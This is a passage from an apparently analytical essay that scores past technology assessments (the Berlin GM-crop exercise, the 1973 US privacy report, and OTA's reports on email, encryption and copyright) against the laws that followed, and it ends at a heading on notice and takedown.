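The main finding was that plants carry no special risks merely because they are genetically engineered. Conventional breeding also produces unexpected toxins and other side effects. The participants thought herbicide-resistant crops were unlikely to invade wild habitats, because resistance helps a plant only where people spray the herbicide.

The organisers still recommended extra safeguards: tests for unintended changes in the plant's chemistry, and long-term monitoring after a crop went on sale. They justified the chemical tests mainly by public concern, since they did not think the plants were more dangerous than others. They suggested that governments could drop these rules if no problems appeared. Everyone, including the industry representatives, eventually agreed that engineered food should be labelled so that consumers could choose, whatever their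 reasons. Some participants had objected that activists would use the labels to organise boycotts, but the organisers replied that consumers were entitled to boycott.

The sharpest remaining dispute was about a "fourth hurdle". Regulators already assessed whether a product was safe, effective and of good quality, and the critics wanted them to assess whether society needed it too. Most participants opposed this, saying that markets should decide what people need and that a regulatory agency had no democratic mandate to do so.

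### Why the environmental groups left

The groups withdrew at the start of the final conference in June 1993. According to van den Daele and colleagues, they gave four main reasons. Unpaid participation was using up their resources, they had not had time to check the documents, they doubted the fairness of the working group's summaries, and companies had applied to release herbicide-resistant plants without telling the other participants. The groups offered to stay if they were given about a fifth of the final report for a dissenting opinion and DM 50,000 to write it. The organisers said the money had run out, and an earlier committee decision barred dissents that others could not answer.

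*Partizipative Technikfolgenabschätzung* (Gill 1993) gives the critics' side. Gill had spoken for the Gen-ethisches Netzwerk, a campaign group that left much earlier. He wrote that the chemical company Ciba-Geigy had said at the start that it would do without the technology, and that participants later learned from a press release that it was developing resistant soybeans with Monsanto. The draft conclusions made a stack of paper about 20 centimetres high, and part of it arrived at the last minute. In Gill's account, van den Daele told the final conference that he was no "political eunuch" and that he had wanted the assessment to turn the groups away from senseless resistance.

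The two accounts agree on many of the facts. The organisers conceded that the companies' plans were a serious grievance, but said one firm had agreed to postpone its application until after the final conference, which was then delayed by six months. They also pointed out, correctly, that the groups could have contested the drafts at the conference or in writing afterwards. However, this would have given a few overstretched organisations more of the work they were complaining about. Levidow calls the groups' position a "participation trap" because they could either argue within a frame they rejected or lose their standing as experts.

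The withdrawal matters for scoring because the groups never endorsed the conclusions. The remaining participants settled what the law should require without the people best placed to say how the opposition would behave.

### The law that followed

The European Community had adopted its main rules before the Berlin assessment began. Two directives of April 1990 covered work with engineered organisms in laboratories and factories (90/219) and their release into the environment (90/220). A company that wanted to sell an engineered crop applied to one member state, and the others could object. The assessment can therefore be judged only on whether its participants foresaw how these rules would change.

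In March 1996 the British government announced that BSE, or "mad cow disease", had probably infected people, after years of assuring the public that beef was safe. Monsanto's herbicide-resistant soybeans won European approval the next month, and an insect-resistant maize followed in December. France refused to register the maize for planting, and Austria and Luxembourg blocked its import. From October 1998 to May 2004 the European Union (EU) approved no new engineered crops. In June 1999 five governments, including those of France and Denmark, declared that they would block approvals until the EU had rules on labelling and on tracing products through the food chain.

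Directive 2001/18 replaced the 1990 release directive. It limited approvals to ten years and required companies to monitor their crops after sale. Two 2003 regulations extended labelling to food made from engineered crops even when no altered DNA remained, and required businesses to keep records so that inspectors could trace the food. Approvals then resumed, but several governments kept banning crops that the EU had authorised. *Rückblick auf die Grüne Gentechnik in Europa* (van den Daele and Broer, 2021) reports that EU reviewers never found the new safety evidence that these governments claimed to have. The European Commission eventually stopped trying to overturn the bans. A 2015 directive let member states prohibit cultivation on grounds such as land use, farm policy or socioeconomic effects, and more than half of them did so.

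In July 2018 the Court of Justice ruled that the EU's rules on genetically modified crops also cover gene editing, which changes DNA at a chosen place, often without adding a gene from another species. The 2001 directive exempts plants bred through mutation, and companies had hoped edited plants would qualify. The court limited the exemption to older techniques with a long safety record, such as causing mutations with radiation or chemicals.

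The Commission proposed a separate regulation on new genomic techniques in July 2023, and negotiators for the Parliament and the member states reached a provisional agreement in December 2025. Under the agreement, plants with limited edits that conventional breeding could also have produced would be exempt from most of the rules, including food labelling, but their seed would still carry a label. Plants edited to tolerate herbicides would remain subject to the stricter rules. The Parliament and the member states then had to formally approve the text before it could become law.

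| Question debated in Berlin | Participants' position | Later EU law |
|---|---|---|
| Label food that contains engineered genes or their products? | Agreed | Required in part from 1997 and fully under the 2003 rules |
| Label oil or sugar with no trace of the engineering? | Divided | Required under the 2003 rules |
| Label cheese made with an engineered enzyme? | Agreed | Not required |
| Monitor crops after sale? | Recommended | Required under the 2001 directive |
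| Weigh changes in herbicide use when approving the crop? | Organisers left this mainly to pesticide law | Included in the 2001 directive |
| Allow refusal on social or economic grounds? | Mostly opposed | Allowed for national cultivation bans from 2015 |
| Relax the extra rules if no harm appears? | Suggested | Rules became stricter; the 2025 agreement would relax them for some edited plants |

The participants predicted the later rules on labelling and monitoring well. There is little evidence that they caused these rules. Levidow concludes that the exercise mostly reinforced existing German policy, and Gill had predicted that it would change little. Their success is therefore better evidence of foresight than that of the Asilomar scientists, who helped to write the rules that followed. The predictions were not very difficult, though, because the Commission had proposed a regulation on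 novel foods in 1992 and consumer groups were already asking for labels.

The participants were wrong about the broader direction of policy. The organisers thought that experience without accidents would allow governments to relax the rules. Van den Daele and Broer maintain that no later research has overturned the finding of no special risks, yet the rules became stricter. Both writers took part in the assessment and clearly regret the outcome, but their account of the law supports the critics on one point, that safety evidence alone did not decide the outcome. They report that Germany's Constitutional Court upheld the country's restrictive statute in 2010, citing intense public controversy as well as unsettled science about long-term effects.

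### Did the assessors study the wrong question?

A common explanation for the poor forecast is that assessors treated GM crops as a question of biological risk, while the public was arguing about trust and power. Van Zwanenberg, Ely and Stirling, in *Emerging Technologies and Opportunities for International Science and Technology Foresight* (2009), argue that assessments in general depend on early and often unstated choices about what counts as the problem. The Berlin programme fits this description. Of its twenty expert reports, six dealt mainly with the risks of the plants and seven with the risks of the herbicides. The organisers admitted that their choice of reports was one reason political issues were underestimated.

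British officials made a similar misjudgement about genetically modified crops, which were probably the most contentious part of biotechnology by 1999. Levidow reports that when London's Science Museum organised a consensus conference on plant biotechnology in 1994, the research council paying for it was reluctant until it heard that crops were "the least contentious" part of biotechnology.

The organisers reasonably replied that critics of genetic engineering spoke publicly about risk, so an assessment of the public debate had to examine risk. Critics spoke that way partly because companies in Germany have a constitutional right to innovate, and the state needs evidence of harm to stop them. Van den Daele later said that the groups' real objections concerned social goals and that they should have stated those objections openly. The groups had tried something like this in 1991, when they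 asked for the comparison with organic farming, but the organisers ruled that comparison out of scope.

*Democratising the Policy Process on the Environmental Release of Genetically Modified Organisms* disputes van den Daele's reading of the exercise. The article treats uncertainty as the central problem and argues that policy made under uncertainty follows a different logic from policy based on known risks. This helps to explain why showing that a particular hazard was unlikely did so little to calm the dispute.

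The BSE scandal is a plausible reason for the timing of the halt and for the spread of resistance to countries such as Britain, where there had been little public debate. It probably made official reassurance about food much less believable, and it came just before the first shipments of engineered soybeans. But it cannot explain why Europe chose special laws, because those laws came before the 1996 announcement. The Danish, German and European release laws were all in force by the end of 1990. Norway's gene technology act of 1993 required officials to consider whether a release would benefit the community, and Austria's of 1994 allowed the government to ban products that placed an unacceptable burden on society.

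The US Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) report *A New Technological Era for American Agriculture* (1992) warned that confidence in institutions was falling and that a lack of public acceptance could keep some products out of use even after regulators had approved them. It also correctly predicted that herbicide-tolerant crops would arrive by the mid-1990s and insect-resistant ones by the mid to late 1990s. The report was about the United States, where farmers adopted the crops quickly, but its warning about public acceptance fit Europe much better. European supermarket chains dropped engineered ingredients under pressure from Greenpeace, and few farmers outside Spain ever planted the crops. OTA's 1991 report compared 16 countries and listed the regulatory climate among the factors that might decide whether American biotechnology could compete, but this is too general to count as a forecast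 of European law.

Some participatory assessments did record the wider concerns, and Sclove argues that lay panels help predict public opinion. A second Danish panel, in 1999, asked for measures to stop a few companies from monopolising engineered products, but the halt had already begun, so the panel was reporting current opinion. The Danish meetings of the late 1980s and the groups' demands in Berlin are stronger evidence because they came before the halt. Even so, Levidow found that Danish and German officials tended to turn such concerns into stricter checks on physical risk, which were easier to write into regulation.

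### Issue, instrument and timing

| Who expected or proposed what | Issue | Instrument | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|
| German inquiry commission, 1987: binding safety rules and a pause on releasing microbes | Right about releases, but the main conflict was over crops | Right about a binding law | No date for the law, which came in 1990 |
| Danish lay panel, 1987: no animals in the research programme | Right, but narrow | Right, because parliament took the advice | Immediate |
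| NOAH's conferences, late 1980s: labelling, patents and farming methods | Right | Too broad to score | No date |
| Berlin participants, 1993: labels and monitoring, but no test of social need | Right about consumer choice, weak on politics | Right on the first two, partly wrong on the third | No date; the main rules came in 2001 and 2003 |
| Environmental groups in Berlin, 1991–93: ask whether farming needs the crops | Right | Partly right; national bans on social grounds came in 2015 | No date |
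| OTA, 1992: public distrust could block approved crops | Right for Europe, mostly wrong for the United States | None named | Right about when the crops would arrive |

None of these assessors forecast a six-year halt in approvals. The organisers of the Berlin exercise came closest to anticipating the politics, writing in a footnote to their 1997 summary that the demand for a test of need might yet succeed through referendums, for instance in Austria and Switzerland. In 2005 Swiss voters did impose a moratorium on growing engineered crops, but not a test of need.

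The Berlin score also depends on whose statements count as the assessment. The agreed conclusions cover the biology carefully but are a poor guide to the politics. The objections that organisers set aside in 1991 were a better guide to the 2015 rules, but legislators would have had to look for them in the record of a dispute about procedure.

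## Electronic mail, personal data and encryption

American expert reports on computers and privacy were among those that most closely matched later statutes. But the advisers often worked alongside the people who drafted the law, so the matches are weaker evidence of foresight than they seem. On encryption, by contrast, the government failed to establish a system that its own officials had designed.

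### The 1973 principles

In the early 1970s government departments and credit bureaus were moving their files on people from paper to computers. Elliot Richardson, the US Secretary of Health, Education, and Welfare, set up a committee to study the dangers and recommend safeguards. Willis Ware, a computer specialist at the RAND Corporation, was chairing it when it reported in July 1973. In the Department of Health, Education, and Welfare's *Records, Computers and the Rights of Citizens*, the members wrote that most of them had felt little urgency at first. They changed their minds while hearing more than 100 witnesses, and agreed on five principles:

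- No organisation may keep a system of personal records whose existence is secret.
- People must be able to find out what a record contains about them and how the organisation uses it.
- People must be able to stop an organisation from using information for a new purpose without their consent.
- People must be able to correct or amend their records.
- Organisations must make sure that their data are reliable enough for the intended use, and take precautions against misuse.

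The committee wanted Congress to write these principles into a "Code of Fair Information Practice" for every automated system of personal data, public or private. Violators would face criminal penalties, injunctions and class actions for damages.

Congress passed the Privacy Act in December 1974, 17 months after the report. *History of the Privacy Act of 1974* calls the report one of the more significant influences on the Act, and the Act's wording supports this. The committee had asked for a yearly public notice of the "existence and character" of each system, and the original Act required one in the same words. But the Act bound only federal agencies, not companies. It also weakened the third principle considerably by letting agencies disclose records without consent for a "routine use", meaning one compatible with the purpose for which they had collected the data.

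The principles also resemble later international rules, including the OECD's non-binding privacy guidelines of 1980 and the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which was adopted in 2016 and has applied since May 2018.

| 1973 principle | Privacy Act, 1974 | OECD guidelines, 1980 | GDPR, 2016 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No secret systems | Public notice of each system | Openness | Duty to inform people about the use of their data |
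| Access to one's record | Right of access | Individual participation | Right of access |
| No new use without consent | Consent, except for "routine uses" and other exemptions | Purpose specification and use limitation | Purpose limitation, with consent as one of several legal grounds |
| Correction | Right to request amendment | Individual participation | Right to rectification |
| Reliable, protected data | Accuracy and security duties | Data quality and security safeguards | Accuracy, integrity and confidentiality |

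The OECD added a general limit on collecting data. The GDPR went much further by requiring a legal ground for any use of personal data, giving people a right to have their data erased in some cases, and allowing fines of up to 4% of a company's worldwide turnover.

Congress partly adopted the 1973 report's proposals in the Privacy Act. The report's influence on European law is less direct. The IT Law Wiki's claim that its principles formed the basis for all later codes and laws on collecting information is too strong. The German state of Hesse had passed a data protection law in 1970, and Sweden passed a national one in May 1973, two months before the American report came out. The American committee had also studied reports from Canada, Britain and Sweden. Experts in several countries were reaching similar conclusions at about the same time, and the OECD later brought many of their ideas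 together.

The committee also considered an independent federal regulator but decided against one, preferring to enforce the rules through courts and lawsuits by the people affected. European governments instead gave the main job of enforcement to data protection authorities.

The United States still has no general federal privacy statute in late 2026. Congress has instead passed laws for particular kinds of data, such as cable television subscriptions in 1984, video rentals in 1988 and children's data online in 1998. The latest attempt at a general law is H.R. 8413, which a House Republican introduced on 22 April 2026. Zweifel-Keegan and Botero (2026), in *SECURE Data Act*, described it as the first major attempt in this Congress to set comprehensive consumer privacy rules, a task otherwise left to the states. A House subcommittee considered the bill at a hearing on 3 June, according to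 *House of Representatives Considers Comprehensive Data Privacy Legislation* (2026), in which the advocacy group Citizens Against Government Waste argues for a national law. Kerry (2026), in *Springtime in Washington means it's time for another round of federal privacy legislation*, thought the bill deepened existing divisions and would struggle to win bipartisan support. One reason is that it would override many state privacy laws. A similar dispute over state and local powers helped stop the recombinant DNA bills of the 1970s.

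### The gap that OTA found

By the mid-1980s companies such as MCI and CompuServe were selling electronic mail, and it was unclear whether the law protected it. The main federal wiretap law, Title III of a 1968 crime act, covered only "aural" interception, meaning the capture of audible speech, and only for messages on common carriers, the networks that serve the general public. Police needed a warrant to open a sealed letter, but the wiretap law did not stop anyone from copying the same text while it travelled over a telephone line as data.

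The Office of Technology Assessment's *Federal Government Information Technology: Electronic Surveillance and Civil Liberties* (October 1985) identified five points at which someone could read an electronic message: on the sender's computer, during transmission, in the recipient's mailbox, on any printed copy before it was posted, and in the copy kept by the mail company. OTA found little or no legal protection at most of these points. It was especially concerned about the company's copy, because the Supreme Court had ruled in *United States v. Miller* (1976) that bank customers had no constitutional right to protect the bank's records of their transactions, and a court might say the same about mail.

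The warning came before the practice was common. OTA surveyed 142 parts of the federal government, leaving out the main intelligence agencies. Only one said it was already monitoring or intercepting electronic mail, and five more said they planned to.

OTA gave Congress three options. Option A was to protect electronic mail at every stage as strongly as first-class post. Option B was to vary the protection by stage, with more for the sender's computer and the recipient's mailbox. Option C was to wait for the market and the courts. OTA did not formally recommend an option, but it plainly favored waiting least. It wrote that the time appeared ripe for guidance and that court rulings would "fall short of a national policy".

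### What Congress enacted

President Reagan signed the Electronic Communications Privacy Act on 21 October 1986, almost exactly a year later. The table compares the Act with option A, the most detailed of the three options.

| Where someone could read a message | OTA's option A | The 1986 Act |
|---|---|---|
| Sender's computer | Require a court order based on probable cause | No specific protection for private computers |
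| Transmission | Extend the wiretap law to all data sent over wires | Extended it to data sent by wire, radio or optical systems, including on private networks |
| Recipient's mailbox | Require a court order based on probable cause, whoever owns the machine | Warrant for messages stored for up to 180 days; weaker rules after that |
| Printed copy before posting | No separate proposal | No separate rule |
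| Company's copy | Set out the customer's rights and the company's duties | Limited what companies could disclose, with the same 180-day rule for government access |

Assessment and later law match best on the transmission of messages, although even there Congress gave electronic mail less protection than telephone calls. The *Electronic Communications Privacy Act of 1986* (1986), as printed in the Congressional Record, limits the remedies for illegal interception of electronic messages. A defendant could use the wiretap law to ask a court to exclude an illegally recorded call, but had to show a constitutional violation to exclude an illegally intercepted email.

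The rules on stored mail looked more like option B, because protection varied by stage, but Congress drew a line at 180 days, which OTA had not suggested. Until then, investigators needed a warrant, which a judge grants only on probable cause. After that, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Electronic Communications Privacy Act of 1986* (1986), they could give the customer notice and use a subpoena, which can be issued without a judge's approval. The committee also says that the drafters modelled the stored-mail rules on a statute about bank records, whereas OTA had pointed to the rules on cable television subscribers.

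OTA had also suggested treating all telephone calls alike, but the Act did not cover the radio part of cordless calls until a 1994 amendment. It also set a maximum fine of $500 for a first offender who listened to an unscrambled cellular call without an illegal or commercial purpose. Congress left OTA's options on video surveillance and a federal data protection board out of the Act.

### Forecast or participation?

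Legislators had been working on the problem for two years before OTA reported. The Department of Justice's *Electronic Communications Privacy Act of 1986 (P.L. 99-508)*, a list of official documents, shows House hearings on civil liberties and surveillance from November 1983. Senator Patrick Leahy wrote to the attorney general in January 1984 to ask whether the wiretap law covered electronic mail, and the Senate committee later said the legislation began with that letter and the department's vague reply.

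On 1 October 1984 Representative Robert Kastenmeier, who chaired the House subcommittee responsible, introduced the House of Representatives' *Electronic Surveillance Act of 1984* (1984), which simply deleted the word "aural" from the definition of interception. In the Congressional Record (1984), Kastenmeier said the law's major loophole was its limit to audible communications, which left data transmissions unprotected. OTA's later finding on transmission centered on this gap. Kastenmeier and Leahy introduced fuller, identical bills in September 1985.

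Kastenmeier had also requested the OTA study. He released it on 24 October 1985 at his own hearing on his bill, according to the hearing record, the House Judiciary Committee's *Electronic Communications Privacy Act* (1986). Fred Weingarten, the OTA manager who testified that day, told members that a comprehensive approach like theirs might be the only technologically feasible one. OTA's advisory panel included Jerry Berman, a lawyer for the American Civil Liberties Union, which was lobbying on the legislation. OTA's outside reviewers included Michael Cavanagh of the Electronic Mail Association, who had testified at the first hearing on the bill.

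OTA's analysis was clear, and the Senate committee quoted its finding that existing protections were "weak, ambiguous, or non-existent". But OTA was helping legislators with work already under way, so the close match in subject and date is weak evidence of foresight.

Weingarten made a better forecast in his testimony, warning the subcommittee that defining particular services in law, such as a "phone call" or "electronic mail", would be "like trying to write with ink on flowing water". Congress avoided this mistake by defining an electronic communication broadly, but its rules on stored mail depended on how people used one service in 1986.

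### How the stored-mail rules aged

The 180-day line made some sense when storage was scarce. Calabrese (2015) told the House Judiciary Committee that disk space was so expensive in 1986 that nobody contemplated long-term storage, and that legislators assumed users had abandoned any message left on a server for six months. The Senate committee noted in 1986 that providers often kept copies for about three months. OTA had not anticipated long-term storage either. Its analysts described the company's copy as a billing aid and a backup in case the customer lost a message. By the mid-2000s, free services offered enough space for people to keep years of correspondence, most of which had less legal protection than a paper letter kept at home.

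Congress tried several times to fix the rule. In September 2000 the House Judiciary Committee voted 20 to 1 for a bill that would have required a warrant for mail stored for up to a year (Gildea, *House Judiciary Committee Approves E-Privacy Bill*, 2000), but the bill did not become law. The House Judiciary Committee's *Email Privacy Act* (2016) accompanied a later bill to update the protections, which the House passed 419 to 0 but the Senate never voted on.

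In June 2004 a federal appeals court ruled that the wiretap law did not cover messages that a provider's computer stored even for a moment. The decision alarmed privacy advocates, according to eWeek's *E-mail Privacy Debate Heads to Congress*. Because computers briefly store nearly all email in transit, the ruling threatened the most successful part of the 1986 Act. The full court reversed it in 2005.

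In 2010 another appeals court decided *United States v. Warshak*, in which investigators had obtained about 27,000 of a businessman's emails without a warrant. The judges held that the Fourth Amendment, which forbids unreasonable searches, protects the contents of email that a provider stores, and that the 1986 Act was unconstitutional so far as it allowed the government to get them without a warrant. They compared the customer to a hotel guest or tenant. OTA had made a similar argument in 1985, that renting a mailbox from a company implied property rights and should therefore carry an expectation of privacy, but it was more doubtful about the company's own copies. After the ruling, large providers began to insist on warrants, and the Justice Department largely accepted this in practice.

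The same OTA report contains a more impressive forecast in its chapter on telephones. Cellular service was new, but companies could already tell roughly where a caller was, and some recorded this for billing. The analysts expected companies to use smaller cells as the phones became popular, which would make tracking more precise. They suggested requiring investigators to get a court order for the records. Congress did not require probable cause for such records in 1986. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), 33 years after the OTA report, the Supreme Court ruled that police generally need a warrant to obtain a week or more of a person's past location records.

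### Encryption

Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. In 1985 OTA's analysts considered it the only generally effective technical protection, but still too expensive and cumbersome for wide use. At Kastenmeier's hearings, Philip Quigley, a cellular executive, estimated that encryption for mobile calls was about five years away and would cost each customer around $500. Both saw encryption mainly as a safeguard that people could not yet afford, and neither discussed what the government would do if it became cheap.

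OTA took up that conflict in *Defending Secrets, Sharing Data* (1987), which examined how far the National Security Agency (NSA), the government's codebreaking service, should control computer security outside the military. Congress soon passed a bill giving the lead on standards for unclassified federal computers to a civilian agency, now the National Institute of Standards and Technology. As with electronic mail, the timing is weak evidence of foresight, because the House had passed the bill in June, four months before OTA reported.

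The conflict became much sharper in April 1993, when the Clinton administration announced the Clipper chip, which would encrypt telephone calls with a secret method designed by the NSA. Each chip had its own key, which the government split into two parts and stored with two separate agencies. Every encrypted call carried a data field that identified the chip. Under this arrangement, called key escrow, investigators with legal authority to listen could use the field to obtain both parts of the key and decode the call. The administration made the system a voluntary federal standard in February 1994.

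OTA's *Information Security and Privacy in Network Environments* followed in September 1994. The analysts wanted Congress to review national encryption policy instead of leaving it to the executive branch. Their options included pausing further use of key escrow during the review, moving the stored keys outside the executive branch, and changing the export controls that kept American firms from selling strong encryption abroad. They did not say which outcome was likely. By then Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T Bell Laboratories, had shown that a user could defeat the escrow and still use the encryption by forging the identifying field.

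Few people bought Clipper devices. Buyers had little reason to pay for a phone whose calls the American government could decode when free software and foreign products offered strong encryption without escrow. Later plans for companies to hold the keys also failed. In 1997 a House committee approved a bill that would have required access for investigators, but Congress never passed it. In January 2000 the administration removed most limits on exporting commercial encryption. Software companies had pressed for the change, and rival products were already on sale abroad.

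Some opponents of Clipper had warned that voluntary escrow would become compulsory. A strict scorer would count this as a false alarm, but the warning helped to organise the opposition, so it may have prevented such a law. The administration's failure is easier to interpret, because its officials could not make customers adopt the federal standard they had written.

### Scoring privacy and encryption

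| Who expected or proposed what | Issue | Instrument | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1973 committee: a code for all automated personal data systems | Right | Right for federal agencies, which followed its advice; wrong for American companies; partly right for Europe | No date; the Privacy Act came 17 months later |
| OTA, 1985: protect electronic mail at every stage | Right, but already before Congress | Mostly right for transmission, partly right for stored mail | No date; the Act came a year later |
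| OTA, 1985: require a court order for cellular location records | Right | Right, but a court imposed it | No date; the ruling came in 2018 |
| OTA, 1987 and 1994: settle who controls civilian encryption | Right, but already in dispute | Options only | No date |
| Clinton administration, 1993: key escrow as the usual form of encryption | Right about the conflict with police access | Wrong | Wrong |

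OTA's analysis of electronic mail also left out an important case, in which an American company stores a customer's messages in another country. The Congressional Research Service's *Stored Communications Act* (2015) describes disputes in the lower courts over whether the 1986 Act applied to such data, and a bill to settle the question. Congress settled it in 2018 with a different law, the CLOUD Act, which requires providers served with a valid order to hand over data no matter where they store it.

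## Online platforms and digital copyright

An online platform such as YouTube displays what its users post, so lawmakers have had to decide whether the company is liable for a pirated film or a libel that a user uploads. OTA published a report on copyright in 1986 and one on communications in 1990, when the forerunners of these platforms were still small. Its analysts anticipated the later law on digital locks unusually well, but wrote very little about the liability of intermediaries, the companies that carry or store other people's material.

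### Copying becomes hard to police

Leading members of both judiciary committees requested the Office of Technology Assessment's *Intellectual Property Rights in an Age of Electronics and Information* (1986). One was Robert Kastenmeier, who was then sponsoring the electronic mail privacy bill. Its advisory panel included Jack Valenti, president of the film studios' trade association, and George Minot, a senior executive at the online service CompuServe.

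Copyright law relied on owners to find infringers and sue them. The report's fourth chapter, *Impact of Technology on Enforcement of Intellectual Property Rights*, explains why this used to work. Anyone who wanted to sell pirated books needed presses, paper, skilled workers and a public market, all of which were hard to hide. With a computer, people could make perfect copies at home for almost nothing. Optical fibre in laboratories could already carry the text of 100 novels about 100 miles in one second. OTA concluded that these changes were making lawsuits by owners "largely ineffective" as a way to control distribution. It also commissioned a public survey, in which the vast majority of respondents found some kinds of unauthorised copying acceptable.

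This forecast was right. Napster, a service for swapping music files, appeared in 1999, and record companies soon won a court order against it. Between 2003 and 2008 they took legal action against roughly 35,000 individuals, but file sharing continued.

The analysts expected copyright owners to turn to technical controls instead. Some owners already sold copy-protected disks or scrambled their broadcasts. Others might embed "signatures" in recordings to trace copies, or keep a program on their own computers and charge customers to use it over a telephone line, much as many software companies do today. Every technical expert OTA consulted said that no such control would stop a determined opponent. The analysts also worried that effective controls can block lawful uses and, unlike copyrights, do not expire. They wrote that policymakers might have to weigh the benefits of these controls against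 the harms of restricting public access and monitoring what people read and watch.

### The law on digital locks

OTA suggested that copy-protection locks might need their own laws. Congress could ban devices for breaking the locks, outlaw breaking a lock even if no infringement followed, or add penalties for infringers who broke one. OTA saw two drawbacks to banning devices. The ban would cover tools with legitimate uses, because people sometimes have a legal right to copy, and Congress would have to define the banned tools precisely while the technology kept changing.

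Twelve years later, Congress adopted versions of the first two ideas in the Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998. The Act forbids breaking a lock that controls access to a work, such as the encryption on a DVD. It also forbids trade in tools for breaking locks on access or copying. It does not forbid breaking a lock that only prevents copying, because a person with lawful access may be entitled to copy parts of the work.

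The first drawback soon came up in court. In 2000 a federal judge in New York barred the hacker magazine *2600* from distributing a program that decrypted DVDs. An appeals court upheld the order the next year, rejecting the argument that buyers needed such programs to make fair use of their discs.

Congress tried to protect public access with exemptions, including some for reverse engineering and security testing. Every three years the Librarian of Congress can also exempt other uses that the ban would harm. But these temporary exemptions cover only the act of breaking a digital lock, so a person may be allowed to break one but still be unable to buy a tool to do it.

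The match is fairly good evidence of foresight, because the Act had more immediate sources than OTA's report. A Clinton administration working group proposed a ban on circumvention devices in 1995, and an international copyright treaty of December 1996 required its members to legally protect digital locks. However, OTA's analysts had a precedent in broadcasting, where Congress had restricted the interception of satellite signals in 1984. They wrote only that such laws "may be necessary", so a strict scorer would give them partial credit for predicting the instrument.

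### Royalties, and some early dates

*Strategic Choices for Congress*, the last chapter of the Office of Technology Assessment's report, considers another answer to home copying, a royalty on blank tapes. Consumers seemed fairly willing to accept the royalty, but equipment makers firmly opposed it. The analysts thought it could work for tapes but doubted that anyone could run such a scheme once works travelled online, because collecting and dividing the money would become too complicated.

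The Audio Home Recording Act of 1992 imposed a royalty on digital audio recorders and their blank media, and required the recorders to include a circuit that blocked copies of copies. In 1999 an appeals court ruled that the Act did not cover a portable MP3 player, which took its music from a computer's hard drive. By then computers were becoming the main way to copy music, so the royalty had little effect. OTA's analysts were right about both the royalty and its weakness.

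The analysts were less reliable on dates. They speculated that by 1990 computers might commonly search large collections of books and articles and write summaries in proper English, which could force policymakers to rethink what machines may do with copyrighted text. Courts took up that question in the 2020s, in suits over AI training. But the analysts also asked whether singers might own the sound of their voices, and only two years later an appeals court ruled that Bette Midler could sue over an imitation of her voice in a car advertisement.

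### Networks and access, 1990

The Office of Technology Assessment's *Critical Connections* (1990) covers telephones, broadcasting, cable television and computer networks. Its main concern is unequal access. It predicts that new technology and deregulation will widen the gap between people who can use communication services well and those who cannot, especially the poor, the less educated and people in remote places.

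The Telecommunications Act of 1996 dealt with many of the same subjects:

| Subject of OTA's 1990 report | What Congress did in 1996 |
|---|---|
| Let telephone companies compete with cable television | Lifted the ban, but limited their purchases of local cable systems |
| Redefine "universal service", the basic service that everyone should have | Told regulators to update the definition as technology changed |
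| Subsidise communications for public institutions | Created discounts for schools, libraries and rural health care providers |
| Concentrated ownership of the media | Loosened several ownership limits |
| Require broadcasters to cover public controversies fairly | Passed no such rule |
| Treat essential "navigational tools" as common carriers | Passed no such rule |

The first match is weak evidence of foresight, because federal agencies had been proposing the change since 1988. One commissioner had already warned that telephone companies might buy the cable systems instead of competing with them, which the 1996 limits were meant to prevent. OTA's work on universal service is more impressive. Its analysts argued that people in an information economy would need technical skills and help in finding things as well as a telephone line. The law did the opposite of what their concern about media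 concentration suggested.

The access chapter alone contains 20 options, including both keeping and replacing the existing method of regulating telephone prices. As with OTA's other long lists, finding an eventual law among the options is weak evidence that OTA predicted it.

The passage on navigational tools deserves more credit. The term covered computer menus, television guides, telephone directories and anything else that helps people find information. Eight years before Google was founded, OTA expected such tools to become more valuable as information grew, and noted a fear that their providers could become a new bottleneck to competition. One of OTA's options was to make the most critical tools common carriers, which must serve all customers on fair terms, as telephone companies do. The United States has not done this with search engines, but the European Union's Digital Markets Act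 of 2022 forbids the largest platforms from ranking their own products above those of rivals.

### What OTA wrote about liability

The enforcement chapter of the 1986 report covers the liability of intermediaries in a single sentence. Thousands of hobbyists were running bulletin boards, computers that other people could dial into to leave messages and files. The analysts wrote, citing a 1984 newspaper article, that it was "not clear" whether an operator could be held liable for messages that users posted anonymously. Their chapter on choices for Congress sorts problems into short-term, medium-term and long-term ones, but does not list operators' liability.

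The 1990 report discusses liability for other people's material in a footnote to its chapter on access. The context is whether Congress should require cable companies and other media owners to carry outsiders' material as common carriers. The footnote notes that someone would then have to decide who was responsible for libel and obscenity, and that more objectionable messages might spread if the owners received the same immunity as telephone companies. None of the chapter's 20 options deals with a service that chooses to host its users' posts and also removes some of them, as most platforms do.

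The Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) came closer in a third report, *Science, Technology, and the First Amendment* (1988). According to the Los Angeles Times' *The Nation* (1988), the analysts warned that electronic media could raise new questions of liability, and discussed the difference between primary and secondary publishers. In libel law, a newspaper is a primary publisher and is responsible for whatever it prints. A bookseller is a secondary publisher, usually liable only if it knows or has reason to know that a book is defamatory. The first important court cases about online services depended on this distinction.

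### How Section 230 became law

In 1991 a federal judge in New York dismissed a libel claim against CompuServe over a newsletter that another firm had posted on its service. The judge compared the company to a bookseller because it had not reviewed the newsletter and had no reason to know what was in it. A student paper on libel, *Actual Malice on Computer Bulletin Boards?*, observed that the little law that existed seemed to depend on editorial control.

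A New York state judge reached the opposite result in May 1995. The brokerage firm Stratton Oakmont had sued the online service Prodigy because an anonymous user had accused the firm of fraud. The judge ruled that Prodigy was a publisher because it advertised itself as suitable for families, screened posts for offensive words and appointed volunteers to enforce its rules. Together, the two cases gave services a reason not to moderate at all, since a company that removed some bad posts risked liability for the ones it missed.

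Representatives Christopher Cox, a Republican, and Ron Wyden, a Democrat, wrote a bill to reverse the Prodigy ruling. On 4 August 1995 they offered it on the House floor as an amendment to the telecommunications bill, after the committee had finished its work, and the House adopted it by 420 votes to 4. The Senate had already passed a different measure against online pornography, which set criminal penalties for sending indecent material to minors. Negotiators kept both measures in the Telecommunications Act, which President Clinton signed in February 1996. The Supreme Court struck down the main indecency provisions the next year, but the Cox–Wyden amendment survived as Section 230.

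Under Section 230, courts may not treat an online service as the publisher of material that someone else provided. The law separately protects services that remove objectionable material in good faith. Section 230 does not apply to federal criminal law or intellectual property law. In 1997 an appeals court read the law broadly, holding that a service keeps its protection even after someone tells it that a post is defamatory.

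OTA's 1990 footnote considered immunity only for companies that gave up control over content. Congress later gave services immunity while letting them keep that control, because it wanted them to moderate content.

### Notice and takedown

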